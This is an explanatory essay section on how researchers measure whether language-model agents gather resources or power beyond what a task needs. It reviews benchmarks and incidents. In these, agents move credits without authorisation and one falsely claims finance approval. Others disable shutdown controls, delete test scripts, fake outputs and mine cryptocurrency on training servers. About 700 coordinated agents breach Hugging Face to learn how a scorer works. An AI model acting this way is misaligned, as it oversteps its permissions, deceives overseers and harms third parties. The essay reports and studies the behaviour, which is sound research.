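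### Deciding how much a task needs

To test whether an AI system gathers more resources than it needs, researchers have to decide how much it needs. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, draws the line at short-term survival. It classifies an agent's attack on others as self-preservation if the agent is trying to avoid starving, and as power-seeking if the agent already has enough.

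*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) compares an agent's actions with what its assigned task requires. It defines power-seeking as attempting to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond that requirement. The definition comes from Pan and colleagues, whose 2023 benchmark MACHIAVELLI measured the trade-off between earning reward and avoiding power-seeking in text-based games.

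Azarm and colleagues had each model administer a Linux computer in an isolated test environment. The model received ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. One task was to create an account that could only read log files. An agent that also gave itself unrestricted access would be seeking power. The researchers tested seven models under four conditions, with ten runs per model in each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks. A language model judged the records.

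The judge flagged 51 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a control, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. The judge can therefore detect blatant cases, but it is less clear whether it catches subtle ones, because people reviewed only a sample of the tasks it had not flagged and assumed the rest were harmless.

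Resource acquisition had a separate average score of 0.9%, and GPT-5-mini accounted for more than half of the total. This score is rough, since GPT-5-mini scored 3.7% for resource acquisition but only 0.8% for power-seeking overall, which is supposed to include it. The resource acquisition category covers unnecessary data collection and network exploration as well as hoarding.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, but much of it seems to reflect confusion. After finishing a task, the model would often start the next one on the list without being asked, guessing from its name what it involved. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this flagged behaviour to hallucination rather than strategy. Across models, power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0% of those finished within five. Threatening to terminate the agent for poor results did not raise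 the average rate, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it.

These agents gave up little except turns when they took something extra. Every run also used the same tasks in the same order, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent would have sought the same resources for a different purpose.

### Taking a resource when it helps

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied how useful it was to break the rules. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Three shortcuts involved resources. An agent could take cloud-computing credits from another team to cover a budget shortfall, submit a job under an account with a larger allowance of graphics processors, or draw on a restricted reserve to make an audit pass. The other shortcuts included disabling a shutdown control and leaving hidden notes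 for a later session.

The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, three times for each model. Software determined from the computer's final state whether the agent had taken the shortcut, and the researchers adjusted two results by hand. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The counts for each condition below are calculated from the published totals and differences.

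| Condition | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and a threat to the agent's existence | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

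The most direct evidence comes from the two conditions that permitted a shortcut. Agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it was useless. These models almost never took extra resources or control that did not help with their task.

The models were more willing to break a rule when they could not succeed otherwise. In one blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 made the savings it was allowed to make, found itself 500 credits short and transferred exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The transfer helped GLM-5.1 with its task, and only the other team lost credits. In another run, Gemini Flash said that the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer. A claim like that would make such a loss harder for people to notice.

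Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases of this behaviour, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 cases. The budget task was one of these three, but the other two resource tasks were not. Each task had a different setting and shortcut, so the differences between tasks cannot be attributed to the goal alone. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that evidence that a behaviour is useful for one task does not establish that it is useful across different final goals.

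### Changing the wording

Small changes to a prompt can have a much larger effect than any of these conditions. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short instruction to the end of each of the 76 written scenarios in InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025 in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. One version of the instruction encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other required openness and forbade resisting shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another language model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy.

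| Qwen3 model | Encouraging instruction | Forbidding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 66% | 24% |
| 4B Instruct | 72% | 4% |
| 4B Thinking | 82% | 10% |
| 30B Base | 60% | 25% |
| 30B Instruct | 82% | 3% |
| 30B Thinking | 73% | 4% |

The Base models have had no training in following instructions, and the wording affected them least. This suggests that the high and low rates for the other models partly measure how readily those models follow instructions. Hoscilowicz compared the two instructions with each other rather than with the original prompts, so his figures do not show how often the models would propose such strategies without either instruction. None of the benchmark's six categories is specifically about acquiring resources, and a model that recommends a strategy in writing has not had to carry it out or give anything up for it.

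Other results also suggest that the prompt influences this behaviour. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of covert misbehaviour by agents, an explicit long-term goal raised the rate of misbehaviour to between 74% and 81% for four models, and adding pressure raised it little further. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that later analysis traced much of the apparent resistance to shutdown in one well-known experiment to ambiguous instructions. They also cite Hopman and colleagues, who found that models rarely schemed in realistic settings and that scheming was highly sensitive to phrases encouraging the model to act independently.

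A test's prompt can tell the agent that resources are scarce. *PropensityBench* (2025) includes a scale of pressure on which an agent's remaining processing power falls from over 95% to below 1%. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models under pressure in that benchmark often chose dangerous simulated tools. A rate measured under such pressure is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it already has everything it needs.

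### Agents that took computing power and access

Two incidents outside these tests involved real resources. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes one that occurred while ROME, a language-model agent, was being trained on Alibaba's cloud servers. Security alerts led the developers to reinforcement learning episodes in which the agent had made unauthorised network connections and used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts had not asked for this, and the tasks did not require it.

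This is the clearest reported case of an agent taking a resource that its task did not need, but why the agent did it is unclear. The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training. They do not show that the agent meant to spend the proceeds on anything, or that mining raised its reward. Mining diverted computing power from training, but they do not report whether this made the agent worse at its tasks. The behaviour recurred in several runs, but they did not publish how often it occurred or compare it between tasks.

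In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In August, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The report was written by Redwood's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

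An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets could not be beaten in the way the instructions required, and agents given these targets looked for another way to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. They might have learned more about the scorer by gaining access to Hugging Face, so that access was relevant to getting a passing score, though not to the task as their instructions described it. Their interest in Hugging Face declined once many runs had ended and the attack had produced little that would help them fool the scorer.

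To get this information, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, who had less to lose. In the terms used for the shop, these volunteers had a low opportunity cost.

The agents had many different tasks, so the same information was useful for a range of immediate goals. But they were all trying to satisfy the same scorer, which makes this a narrow form of convergence. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it would have appeared in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the records.

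### Plan, habit or reward?

An agent might take a resource because it is copying behaviour from its training text, which includes stories about power-hungry machines and accounts of employees who bend the rules to meet a deadline. The results for useless shortcuts are evidence against simple imitation of the stories, because a model imitating a power-hungry machine would have little reason to leave a useless resource alone, but they don't rule out imitation of the employees. ROME's training material included terminal sessions from developer forums, so its agent might have copied a familiar routine, though ROME's developers did not test this.

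Training that rewards task success explains more of the evidence. It would lead agents to take resources that help them succeed, more often when the permitted route is blocked. It would also lead them to cheat without gathering anything. In the Linux tests, GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling with a task for 15 turns, and GPT-5-mini built a fake program that gave the expected outputs. Both models exploited the tests in 8 to 9% of tasks, several times their rates of power-seeking. The cryptocurrency mining fits this explanation less well, unless it raised the agent's reward in a way the developers missed.

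Instrumental reasoning and reward for success can also work together. Training may make a system persistent in trying to pass a test, and the system may then reason that it needs more access to do so. Investigators would need the training records to find out whether training rewarded gaining the extra access itself. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the behaviour.

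No study described here has measured how much a trained system gathers across many unrelated final goals in the same environment. Such a test would offer every agent the same resource, make it give up time or reward to get it, and record how much it took beyond what its goal required. Increasing the time or reward given up would show whether the agents took that loss into account, as an optimal agent in the shop would. Existing tests mostly count how often an agent oversteps a limit, so an agent that takes 500 credits to cover a shortfall of 500 scores the same as one that takes 50,000. The tests are also short. Azarm and colleagues suggest tasks lasting days or weeks, which would give an agent time to accumulate resources and show whether it then spent them or kept gathering.
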